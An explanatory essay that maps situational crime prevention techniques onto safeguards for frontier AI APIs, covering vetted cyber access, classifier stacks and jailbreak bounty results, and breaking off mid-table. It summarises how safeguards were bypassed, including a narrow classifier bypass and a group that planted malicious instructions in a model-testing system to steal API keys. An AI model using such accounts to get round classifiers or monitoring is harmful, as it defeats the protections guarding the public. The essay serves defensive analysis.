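# Situational crime prevention applied to the misuse of frontier AI APIs

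## The 25 techniques and how access to a frontier model works

Situational crime prevention is a criminological approach to preventing a specific kind of crime by changing the setting in which it happens rather than the people who commit it. Examples include steering locks on cars, baggage screening at airports and better street lighting. In 2003 the criminologists Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke sorted such measures into 25 techniques under five aims: to make a crime harder, riskier, less rewarding, less provoked and less excusable. The list became a standard inventory, and the College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention*, guidance for police in England and Wales, still links to it.

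A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Most people reach one over the internet, either in a company's app or through its API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on the company's computers. A small share of them use it to break into computer systems, run scams or make sexual images of real people. The provider, the company that runs the model and sells access to it, decides who can use it and on what terms. It can therefore change the setting, and the criminologists' list of 25 techniques is one way to work out what it could change.

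### Opportunity as a cause of crime

The approach grew out of work in the early 1970s at the Home Office Research Unit, the British government's criminological research department. Clarke, who worked there, recalls a study of young people who ran away from training schools. How a school was run explained running away better than the young people's personalities or backgrounds did. If the same was true of theft or violence, a government could reduce crime without first reforming offenders.

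Most criminologists of the day disagreed. They looked for the causes of crime in upbringing, poverty or subculture, and thought that opportunity determined only when and where crimes happened. The disagreement matters in practice because removing opportunities reduces crime if opportunity is one of its causes. Otherwise, blocked offenders would be expected to move to another target, time, place or method, which is called displacement. Clarke and his colleagues avoided the word "cause" in their first publication on the subject, in 1976, partly because they lacked clear evidence, and an early reviewer predicted that the idea would not catch on. Clarke and the sociologist Marcus Felson did not make the causal claim outright until 1998.

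By then they had better evidence, some of it from suicide statistics. Suicides in England and Wales fell by 35% between 1958 and 1977. Over the same years, gas suppliers replaced coal gas, which contains poisonous carbon monoxide, first with oil-based gas and then with natural gas, which contains none. They did this to save money. Domestic gas accounted for half of all suicides at the start of the period and almost none at the end. The decline followed the gas's carbon monoxide content year by year, and few people turned to other methods. Suicide is among the most deeply motivated acts, yet its frequency depended on whether household gas was poisonous. Similarly, motorcycle thefts dropped sharply when Germany began to enforce a helmet law in 1980, apparently because many thieves acted on impulse and a rider without a helmet now stood out.

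Clarke also cites the British Crime Survey, in which a car in a public car park faced eleven times the theft risk of one left for the same time in its owner's driveway, and 225 times that of one in the owner's garage. The survey only compares places, so it is weaker evidence than the gas and helmet cases, where conditions changed for reasons that had nothing to do with suicide or theft.

In *Situational Crime Prevention*, Clarke (1997) defined the approach by three features of its measures. They target highly specific forms of crime. They manage, design or manipulate the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible. They aim to make many different kinds of offender see a crime as harder to commit, more likely to get them caught, less worthwhile or harder to excuse.

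Clarke uses burglary in a British city to show why prevention has to target specific kinds of crime. Burglars who wanted cash or jewellery worked on foot, mostly in older houses near the centre. Burglars who wanted televisions and video recorders needed a car to carry them, so they went to newer suburbs where they could park close to the house without drawing attention. The researchers recommended better security and surveillance at the point of entry for the first group and, for the second, layouts that let residents see the parking places and roads. "Burglary" was too broad a category to be useful, and "AI misuse" is much broader. A person who wants help with a pathogen and a person who resells stolen access have almost nothing in common except the model, so a measure that stops one may not hinder the other at all.

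Situational crime prevention is based on a simple picture of the offender, the rational choice perspective. The criminologists Clarke and Cornish assume that people commit crimes to meet ordinary needs, such as money, status, sex or excitement, and that they weigh effort, risk and reward, often hastily and with poor information. Clarke and Cornish separate the decision to take up a kind of crime, which may stretch over a long period, from the decisions made during the event, which are quick and depend on immediate circumstances. Situational measures act mainly on the event. They also rely more on the certainty of being caught than on the severity of the penalty, because offenders tell interviewers that they pay much closer attention to the immediate chance of capture than to the punishment that might follow.

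Some of the measured effects are large. Clarke reports that screens on post office counters in London cut robberies by a conservatively estimated 40%, that Caller-ID in New Jersey reduced obscene and annoying phone calls by about a quarter, and that aircraft hijackings fell from about 70 a year to about 15 after airports began screening passengers and baggage, although screening was only one contributor to that fall. The book is, by its own subtitle, a collection of successful case studies, so these figures indicate what a well-aimed measure can achieve rather than the average effect.

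### How the list grew, and Wortley's objection

A first classification of techniques appeared in 1980. By 1992 Clarke had twelve, which aimed to increase the effort and risk of offending and reduce its rewards. In 1997 Clarke and Ross Homel brought the number to 16 and added a fourth aim, removing excuses. By then practitioners were applying situational measures to drink-driving, tax evasion, sexual harassment and theft from employers. Otherwise law-abiding people commit these offences and excuse their behaviour, for example by telling themselves they were just borrowing what they took. Clarke and Homel saw a danger that appeals to conscience could become moral education, which is a different enterprise, so they counted an appeal as situational only if it worked at the moment of decision. The message "Shoplifting is stealing" is situational in a shop with a theft problem but not on a school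 noticeboard.

A more basic objection came from Richard Wortley, who worked on the control of prisons. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 40*, a guide for crime analysts, Wortley noticed that crowding, discomfort and rude treatment provoked violence in prisons and pubs alike. Opportunity could not account for this. The theory took for granted somebody already willing to offend, whereas in these places the situation seemed to supply the will. Wortley named four kinds of "precipitator":

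- prompts, such as the sight of other people shoplifting;
- pressures, such as a boss who tells an employee to falsify the accounts;
- permissions, such as the belief that everyone is on the take;
- provocations, such as noise, crowding or a service that keeps failing.

In Wortley's model, precipitators ready a person to offend before the person weighs the drawbacks and benefits. Wortley proposed 16 techniques for controlling precipitators, as a counterpart to Clarke's 16 for reducing opportunities, and warned that conspicuous, heavy-handed controls can provoke people into trying harder.

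Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, accepted the warning and most of the individual techniques, but disputed the reach of the theory. They argued that the effect of a provocation depends on the person. For example, a therapist would interpret an aggressive remark differently from a young man with a reputation to defend. To create a motive where none existed, a provocation must either threaten death or serious injury or recur over a long time in a place that the person cannot leave. Prisons fit that description, but most everyday settings do not. Many crimes also occur without any provocation, whereas none can occur without an opportunity.

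So they merged Wortley's techniques into the existing list rather than set up a second one of equal standing. Most measures against permissions went under "remove excuses". Many of those against prompts, pressures and provocations formed a new fifth column, "reduce provocations". The table shows the resulting techniques, each with an everyday example from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*.

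| No. | Aim | Technique | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Increase effort | Harden targets | Steering column locks |
| 2 | Increase effort | Control access to facilities | Entry phones |
| 3 | Increase effort | Screen exits | Electronic tags on merchandise |
| 4 | Increase effort | Deflect offenders | Street closures |
| 5 | Increase effort | Control tools and weapons | Limits on spray paint sales to juveniles |
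| 6 | Increase risk | Extend guardianship | Going out in a group at night |
| 7 | Increase risk | Assist natural surveillance | Better street lighting |
| 8 | Increase risk | Reduce anonymity | Taxi driver IDs |
| 9 | Increase risk | Use place managers | Two clerks in a convenience store |
| 10 | Increase risk | Strengthen formal surveillance | Security guards |
| 11 | Reduce rewards | Conceal targets | Unmarked bullion trucks |
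| 12 | Reduce rewards | Remove targets | Removable car radios |
| 13 | Reduce rewards | Identify property | Cattle branding |
| 14 | Reduce rewards | Disrupt markets | Monitoring of pawn shops |
| 15 | Reduce rewards | Deny benefits | Ink tags on merchandise |
| 16 | Reduce provocations | Reduce frustration and stress | Efficient queues and polite service |
| 17 | Reduce provocations | Avoid disputes | Fixed cab fares |
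| 18 | Reduce provocations | Reduce emotional arousal | Bans on racial slurs |
| 19 | Reduce provocations | Neutralise peer pressure | "Idiots drink and drive" |
| 20 | Reduce provocations | Discourage imitation | Rapid repair of vandalism |
| 21 | Remove excuses | Set rules | Rental agreements |
| 22 | Remove excuses | Post instructions | "No Parking" signs |
| 23 | Remove excuses | Alert conscience | Roadside speed displays |
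| 24 | Remove excuses | Assist compliance | Litter bins |
| 25 | Remove excuses | Control drugs and alcohol | Breathalysers in pubs |

Deflecting offenders means changing where they go so that they don't meet the target. Electronic tags count as screening exits because they set off an alarm at the door, while ink tags count as denying benefits because they ruin the stolen coat. The techniques in the risk column depend on guardians, who are any people whose presence or attention makes an offence more likely to be noticed or stopped. Techniques 6 and 7 rely on ordinary people, and technique 10 relies on people whose job is to watch. A place manager is whoever controls a setting and can set and enforce its rules, such as a shopkeeper or a bus company.

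### Three kinds of offender

Cornish and Clarke explain the columns using three deliberately crude types of offender. The predatory offender arrives already committed, with few or no scruples and enough skill to keep effort and risk down. Only measures that change effort, risk or reward have much chance against this offender. The mundane offender has a conscience and a stake in society, commits minor or ambiguous offences, and needs an excuse. Removing that excuse may lead the person to give up, even at the last moment. The provoked offender had no settled plan and reacts to situational pressure or provocation.

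The two criminologists compare the method to a computer program whose default setting assumes a predatory offender. The analyst turns on a "moral scruples" switch for a mundane offender, and for a provoked one drops the assumption that the person was already prepared to offend. The criminologists prefer the default for most purposes because measures that stop a committed and competent offender usually stop a hesitant one too, but the reverse is not true. The order of the columns seems to reflect this ranking, with effort, risk and reward ahead of provocations and excuses.

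The ranking rests on a claim about which offenders do most of the damage, and Cornish and Clarke offer no measurements to settle it. They concede that the number of provoked offenders and the amount of crime they commit are hard to estimate. The order could be reversed for a kind of misuse that mostly involves ordinary people acting on a grievance or as a joke. Cornish and Clarke also call the whole scheme "a paper exercise and a provisional one". They put practical convenience ahead of theoretical neatness, several techniques overlap, and a longer list of techniques does not by itself mean more effective prevention.

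### What happens between a user and a model

Applying the 25 techniques to AI requires knowing how people get access to a model. A customer opens an account, usually with an email address and often a phone number, and accepts the provider's terms of use. Paid access also requires a means of payment. App users can then start typing, but API users first need an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying account behind a request. The provider's servers check the key but can't directly check who is using it, so anyone who obtains the key can use the account at its owner's expense.

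The customer's software sends a request that contains the key, some instructions and the text or images to work on. The model then generates an answer. Its training leads it to refuse some requests, though users can sometimes get round a refusal by rewording the request or inventing a harmless purpose. Many providers therefore add safeguard classifiers, which are separate models that read requests or answers and block or flag those they classify as harmful. A classifier may stop a request before it reaches the model, or cut off an answer before it reaches the user. The provider also keeps a log that records at least how many requests each account sent and when. The log often includes the text itself for a limited time, though some business customers negotiate terms under which the provider keeps no text. Staff or automated systems can later search the log for patterns that can't be seen in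 any single request, such as a hundred new accounts sending the same question.

Other companies may operate between the provider and the user. Cloud platforms sell access to models under their own accounts and contracts. App builders put their own product in front of a model, so the provider sees only the builder's key on requests from many thousands of people. Each of these companies is a place manager for part of the setting, and the company best able to recognise an individual user is not always the one that runs the classifiers.

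Access to a frontier model is more tightly controlled than a street or a pub. Everything that passes between user and model goes through the provider's machines, and the provider can change the rules for every customer overnight. This control also strengthens an old complaint about situational prevention. Clarke reports that video surveillance in public places raised fears of Orwellian control and complaints that such measures infringe the freedom and privacy of the law-abiding. A chatbot log can be more intrusive than car park footage of a person walking to a car, because it may hold someone's medical worries or a company's unpublished code.

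The model can also be either a tool for a crime or its target. Clarke uses the term "crime facilitators" for the tools that particular offences require, such as cars, credit cards and weapons. In most misuse the model is a facilitator, and the victim is someone elsewhere who may never have heard of the provider. When somebody steals an API key or copies a model by collecting its answers in bulk, the account or the model is the target. The same measure can therefore fall under different techniques. A limit on the number of requests controls a tool when it restricts a scammer, and hardens a target when it hinders someone trying to copy the model. Clarke accepts such overlaps as unavoidable, and any assignment of AI safeguards to the 25 techniques involves some judgement.

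### A crime script for API misuse

In 1994 Cornish introduced the crime script, the sequence of steps an offender must complete. Ekblom and Hirschfield (2014) describe scripts as a language for the sequence of criminal events and the behaviour around them. A script can begin with planning and continue past the crime to covering tracks and selling stolen goods. Researchers have written scripts for crimes as complex as suicide bombings and the online trade in child abuse images. Scripts are useful in practice because each step is a point where somebody can interfere.

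Misuse of a model through an API breaks down into six steps.

1. **Obtain access.** The offender opens an account, buys access from a reseller, steals a key, or signs up to an app built on the model.
2. **Avoid notice.** The offender hides identity and location, spreads the work over several accounts, or presents the purpose as research or fiction. This continues for as long as the misuse does.
3. **Ask.** The offender sends the requests. If the model refuses, the offender rewords them, or cuts the task into pieces that look harmless one at a time.
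4. **Receive.** The answer gets past any classifier and reaches the offender in a usable form.
5. **Use.** The offender puts the answer to work: runs the code, sends the messages, posts the image, or trains another model on the text.
6. **Profit.** The offender gains something from it, which may be money, a stolen database, political effect or the humiliation of the victim.

Offenders do not always follow these steps in order or complete all of them. A thief who steals API keys to sell them can stop after the first step and leave the rest to the buyers. An offender with an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with software tools, may repeat the asking, receiving and using steps hundreds of times in an afternoon. The provider may then also see part of the use, because the agent sends the result of each action back to the model.

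The information available to a provider changes from step to step. At the first step it has a name, a payment card and perhaps an identity document, but no evidence of intent. At the third it has the full request but often doesn't know the purpose. A security engineer and a criminal hacker may ask for the same flaw in the same program. By the fifth and sixth steps the purpose is clear, but usually to other people, such as the victim, a bank or the police. Honest customers also obtain access, make requests and receive responses, so a measure at any of those three steps affects everyone, and the provider has to weigh its effect on offenders against the burden on honest customers.

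### Earlier applications to computer crime

Researchers had applied the 25 techniques to computing before frontier models became a concern. Hartel and Junger reviewed the techniques to assess how computer and network technology can help prevent crime. Ho, Ko and Mazerolle (2022), in *Situational Crime Prevention (SCP) techniques to prevent and control cybercrimes*, reviewed 352 articles from computer science, criminal justice and criminology. They found that most research drew on only a few of the techniques and rarely explained how a technique would reduce the opportunity for cybercrime.

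A fuller attempt followed in 2024, from the side of professional security practice. The international standard ISO/IEC 27002:2022 lists 93 controls with which an organisation can protect its information, from background checks on staff to encryption. Researchers assigned each control to a single technique. Some of the translations are instructive. Software that stops confidential data from leaving a company screens exits, and the division of a network into separate parts deflects offenders. Backups deny benefits, because a victim who can restore the files has less reason to pay a ransom. The spread across the five aims was very uneven:

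| Aim | Controls in ISO/IEC 27002:2022 |
|---|---|
| Increase effort | 46 |
| Increase risk | 17 |
| Reduce rewards | 17 |
| Reduce provocations | 0 |
| Remove excuses | 13 |

Target hardening alone accounted for 33 of the 93 controls. Seven techniques had none: all five against provocation, plus "alert conscience" and "control drugs and alcohol". This is partly because each control was assigned to only one technique. Policies on acceptable use, for example, might have fit in the provocations column, but the researchers placed them under "set rules".

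They also searched the literature for each technique, screened 1,788 articles, and judged 53 relevant. For eight of the 25 techniques, they found no relevant articles. These results probably understate what security engineers do, because the searches relied on criminologists' phrases, such as "harden targets" and "screen exits", which an engineer writing about firewalls or data leaks has no reason to use.

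There is even less evidence that the techniques work online. *Factsheet Situational Cybercrime Prevention* (2021), from the Dutch crime and law enforcement research institute NSCR, counted only studies that measured cybercrime before and after an intervention and compared the result with a control group. Only experiments with warning banners, short texts that appear when a user tries to enter a system, qualified. The factsheet found no test of that quality for the locks, checks and monitoring on which organisations spend most of their effort.

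No one appears to have published a full mapping of the 25 techniques onto AI APIs. The security mapping cannot simply be reused, because the ISO controls help an organisation protect itself, whereas a provider must also protect strangers from its own paying customers. A mapping for AI APIs may also fill the columns that the security researchers left empty or nearly so, because a model, unlike a firewall, answers every user in words, including those it refuses. The provider can decide whether that answer states a rule, appeals to conscience, offers a lawful alternative or merely annoys the user.

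## Restricting who may use models that can hack: Claude Mythos and verified access

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it did not plan to release to the public. The model could find flaws in software and write exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in) better than all but the most skilled people. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

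People who repair software have to look for the same flaws as people who want to attack it, so Anthropic gave Claude Mythos to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants were to scan and repair their own systems and open-source code, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

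Glasswing combined two of the 25 techniques. It controlled access to a facility (technique 2), as an entry phone does, by limiting the model to a list of approved organisations. The partners removed targets (technique 12), like drivers who take the radio out of a parked car, by repairing software before attackers had a comparable model. The restriction could only delay attackers, so its value depended on how far ahead the model was and how much software the partners repaired in the meantime.

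### How large the jump was

Some critics suspected that the restriction was marketing. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted one who complained that Anthropic was advertising a powerful model that outsiders could not evaluate. But the software developer Simon Willison called the restriction necessary in the title of an April 7 post.

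The British government's AI Security Institute was one of the outsiders that tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on self-contained hacking puzzles and significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Quinn reported for the Scottish technology site Digit that the model attacked vulnerable networks much faster than a person could, but that the institute could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

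In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to write exploits, about seven months ahead of the trend. Sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks, and that its release had caused no catastrophe. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, because Glasswing partners reported many more flaws than before but had also spent much more on looking for them.

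If the seven-month estimate is right, a comparable model would have arrived around November 2026 at the ordinary rate of progress. That is a short time to repair the world's critical software. The estimate applies only to the most advanced models, and downloadable ones would take longer to catch up.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released a public version on June 9. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier, the company had considered all existing safeguards insufficient. The new model came in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, for Glasswing partners.

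Fable's safeguard classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model through its answers. When they detect one, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told about the switch. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The handover deflects offenders (technique 4), much as a street closure keeps drivers away from one corner without banning them from driving. Users can continue, but without the strongest model's help on the risky part. An honest user who triggers a classifier by accident still gets a usable answer, which is less annoying than a refusal.

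The classifiers appear hard to bypass. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours trying and found no universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. But the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic thinks complete prevention is probably impossible and aims to make any remaining jailbreak so slow and costly that the company can notice and stop the attempt before anyone uses the jailbreak on a large scale.

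Researchers at Amazon soon found a narrower bypass that got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

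During the suspension, Anthropic tested whether the bypass had revealed anything that only Fable could do. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security practitioners also thought the export controls were misguided. This supports Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor, but it also shows a limit of deflection, since sending a request to Opus 4.8 withholds only the capabilities that Opus lacks.

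Anthropic's caution also affects honest users, because it deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin. After the Amazon report, it trained a new classifier that stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

Later versions kept the split between Fable and Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, released on September 1, describes the two as configurations of one model. By November 9, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos instead of waiting for an invitation.

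### How vetting works

For security work, applicants go through the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic started it in April to loosen the safeguards on its less powerful models for professionals whose work the classifiers kept interrupting. On October 6 Anthropic added Mythos and divided the programme into three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes.

| Tier | Work covered | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
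|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants first prove their identity. An individual presents a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number, and one administrator applies for everyone. Applicants then describe their security work and how they will use the model.

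Organisations must also declare that they protect their own accounts, because anyone who took over an approved account would gain the access that vetting is meant to restrict. For Defense Access, they must use multi-factor login and replace API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, this tier will no longer allow long-lived keys. Red Team Access also requires background checks, organisation-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic.

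A firm applying for Red Team Access must also show a professional record. An established testing company can use an accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller company without either needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. For Specialized Access, it reviews every organisation together with the US government.

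Some applicants may fail for reasons unrelated to their competence. Anthropic also considers whether a government could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and it is more cautious about those that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Approval unlocks only certain kinds of work. Anthropic told the firm Fintable in an email, *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), that it had adjusted the safeguards to allow the uses described in the application. No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data, and the biology safeguards stay on. On most business products, an administrator must also assign the access to particular staff or workspaces. If an API organisation in either of the upper two tiers exceeds that tier's user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it complies.

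The identity and background checks control access to a facility (technique 2). The tiers control tools (technique 5) by determining which capabilities an approved person receives, much as a shop may sell paint to everyone but spray cans only to adults. A security analyst can get help understanding malware without also getting a tool for writing exploits.

Anthropic continues to monitor users after approving them. It keeps their requests and answers for a limited time, automated systems flag suspicious activity, and staff can review the flags. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it finds a violation. Amazon's cloud service Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of flags, so most customers there cannot join, except organisations that already have permission to use Fable or Mythos without data retention. The provider has no stored text to search for these organisations, so it relies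 more on the original vetting.

That vetting is better at catching impostors than at catching real professionals who also commit crimes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters who claimed to have collected bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) from two of the companies he or she had extorted. One suspected member of a Chinese-speaking espionage group had been an intern at a security company. Much of the evidence that Anthropic requests is evidence of skill, which Cornish and Clarke's predatory offender has along with a commitment to crime.

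### OpenAI's equivalent

OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. On April 30, OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders, according to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). OpenAI had just criticised Anthropic for limiting Mythos, according to a TechCrunch headline cited in the newsletter.

Both companies loosen restrictions for security professionals who identify themselves. They differed more in timing than in approach. By June OpenAI was vetting individual researchers as well as organisations for access to its cyber models, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Anthropic was then choosing which organisations received Mythos and had given no date for a formal application process, which it opened in October. Until October, its verification programme covered only the weaker Opus and Sonnet models.

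Verification can be quick. The newsletter's author hit one of Anthropic's blocks in the morning and was approved by the afternoon. That speed helps a researcher in the middle of a job but leaves little time to investigate an applicant's background.

The US government has influenced both companies' decisions. It imposed the export controls on Anthropic, and it asked OpenAI to limit the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

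### Repairing software before attackers catch up

According to Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Glasswing in June. The original 50 or so had by then found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

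Even after a flaw is found, it remains a target until somebody writes a repair, tests it and persuades users to install it. CyberScoop described this as a bottleneck and cited a joint report in which three security organisations expected that attackers using AI would soon overwhelm many organisations by exploiting flaws faster than defenders could repair them. But the same article reported that customers had repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Security, a scanning product that then ran on the publicly available Opus 4.8, so at least some of the repair work did not need the restricted model.

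A published repair can also help attackers, because it reveals where the flaw was. Anthropic's September report lists racing to exploit newly repaired flaws among the methods of opportunistic criminals. A repair protects organisations that install it promptly but may leave those that update late in more danger than before. The measure therefore works best for software that updates itself, such as a web browser, and less well for equipment such as a hospital machine that staff are afraid to restart.

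### What the misuse record can show

The September report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers in the cyber cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos. The only case involving either model was illicit distillation, which means training a rival model on answers collected in bulk.

This would be likely if the restrictions worked, but it might also have happened if they did not. Fable was public for only about nine weeks of the period because of the June suspension, and Mythos had at most a few hundred customers, all selected. Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects, and an offender skilled enough to get past the classifiers may also be able to avoid the monitoring. Anthropic also chose which cases to publish and describes them as notable rather than typical.

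Offenders may also have had little reason to try Fable or Mythos. The same report describes spies and extortionists running long campaigns on Opus and the smaller models. If those models were good enough, the absence of Fable and Mythos from the record is weak evidence that their safeguards are strong. The handover to Opus 4.8 also looks less reassuring, because it sends a suspected attacker to the family of models that attackers were already using.

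The case of GTG-50020, Anthropic's label for a Russian-speaking criminal group, is more informative because the group clearly wanted a restricted model and failed to get it. The group had previously stolen data from hotel booking and financial technology companies. It obtained an AI vendor's API keys by planting malicious instructions in a system the vendor used to test models automatically, then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days using much the same method. Its stated goal was to get a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes to the model, and all failed.

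Controlling access stopped at least one determined attacker during that period, though one known failure does not show how many other attempts succeeded unnoticed. The vendor's keys gave access to the models the vendor could already use, but not to the unreleased one. Anthropic reports that other groups have tried to reach restricted models through vendors, evaluators and verified-access programmes. Each organisation admitted to such a programme gives attackers another target. To get past identity checks, GTG-50020 lured victims into completing a real verification and then took over their sessions.

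Tests in which the provider knows the right answer in advance would provide better evidence. It could hire testers to apply for access under false identities or misuse approved accounts, and then publish how many it caught.

### The complaint from small defenders

Vetting favours organisations that are easy to vet. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, by the policy institute IAPS, described Glasswing at its launch as limited to a few major technology companies. Axios called Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. During that time, a large security company could use Mythos to improve its products, while a smaller competitor could not. A town council or a volunteer who maintains widely used software faces the same attackers as a bank but has no one to lobby for access.

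*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Anthropic's main answer, which was to share the model's results more widely than the model itself. Since August, business customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos through Claude Security. They receive a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security firms to build Mythos into their products on similar terms. This is another way to control a tool (technique 5), and it means Anthropic does not have to judge every user's intentions.

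Anthropic also created a $35 million fund of usage credits for groups that secure open-source software, after donating $4 million in cash through Glasswing. Small organisations benefit when someone repairs a widely used program. Criminologists call this diffusion of benefits, a fall in crime beyond the targets that a measure was meant to protect. But credits pay for computing, and volunteer maintainers may have a greater need for time to review the repairs.

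The October tiers address more of the complaint. Independent researchers, bug bounty hunters and open-source maintainers can now apply for Defense Access on an ordinary paid plan, and small testing firms can qualify for Red Team Access through the separate route. Individuals still cannot get Red Team Access, however skilled they are, and reviews for that tier are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. A defender who cannot meet the conditions may have to buy services that use Mythos from one of the large security companies that received it first.

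## Blocking help with biological weapons

Vetting controls who receives a capability, but most users of a frontier model are never vetted. Providers therefore try to make the model itself hard to exploit for biological weapons. The offence is getting a model's help to obtain, make or enhance a pathogen or toxin for use as a weapon. It is rare, but a single success could be catastrophic, so providers accept more wrongly blocked requests here than in most other fields.

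### How the safeguards stack

Providers use several safeguards in sequence, so a request that gets past one still has to get past the rest. Developers train the model to refuse. One classifier reads the request before the model answers, and another reads the answer as the model writes it. Staff then investigate some of the flagged accounts. OpenAI uses much the same combination of trained refusals, classifiers and later detection. For users it has flagged as high risk, OpenAI can also make GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of dual-use requests (those that could serve either research or harm).

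Refusal training and the request classifier harden the target (technique 1), as a steering lock does for a car. The offender can reach the model but can't easily get help from it. The answer classifier screens exits (technique 3), as electronic tags do in a shop. Human review is formal surveillance (technique 10), which increases the offender's risk more than the effort required.

Checking the answer helps because users can word a request to hide its purpose, but a useful answer has to contain the dangerous information in some form. The answer may also include more than the user asked for. Checking the request is still necessary because some answers look harmless without the question.

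Developers can also intervene earlier by leaving hazardous material out of the training data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an industry body, lists two drawbacks. The same knowledge supports vaccine development, and a user can supply the missing material in a request.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these filters. The researchers start with a "constitution", a written list of what is permitted, such as explaining high-school chemistry, and what is not, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model generates requests and answers of both kinds, the researchers add translations and paraphrases, and the filters are trained on the result. When a new threat appears, staff can change the list and retrain the filters.

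After every token (a word or part of a word), the answer classifier scores how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the score crosses a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

The researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks because the offender they had in mind had no scientific training. Such a person needs help at many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so the model would have to answer most of their questions reliably and in detail to make a real difference. A filter that lets through an occasional answer may therefore still stop a novice.

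Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The prototype also refused too often, so the researchers built a more practical version and tested it on automated attacks that they had kept out of its training. With the classifiers, the system refused over 95% of these attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. This version raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. These increases are modest, but the human testing was done on the prototype.

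A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two classifiers with one that checks the request together with the answer so far. This made the filter harder to bypass but increased the computation it needed by half. They then added a first check that uses less computation, so that the full classifier runs only on suspicious exchanges.

In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers the model already computes as it writes, so running it takes almost no extra compute. The researchers average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one alarming word doesn't stop an answer. If the average is high enough, the full classifier also checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. In a month of background testing on Claude Sonnet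 4.5, about 5.5% of real traffic went to this second stage.

The table compares the four designs. A high-risk flaw is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Attempts by testers | High-risk flaws | Ordinary traffic refused |
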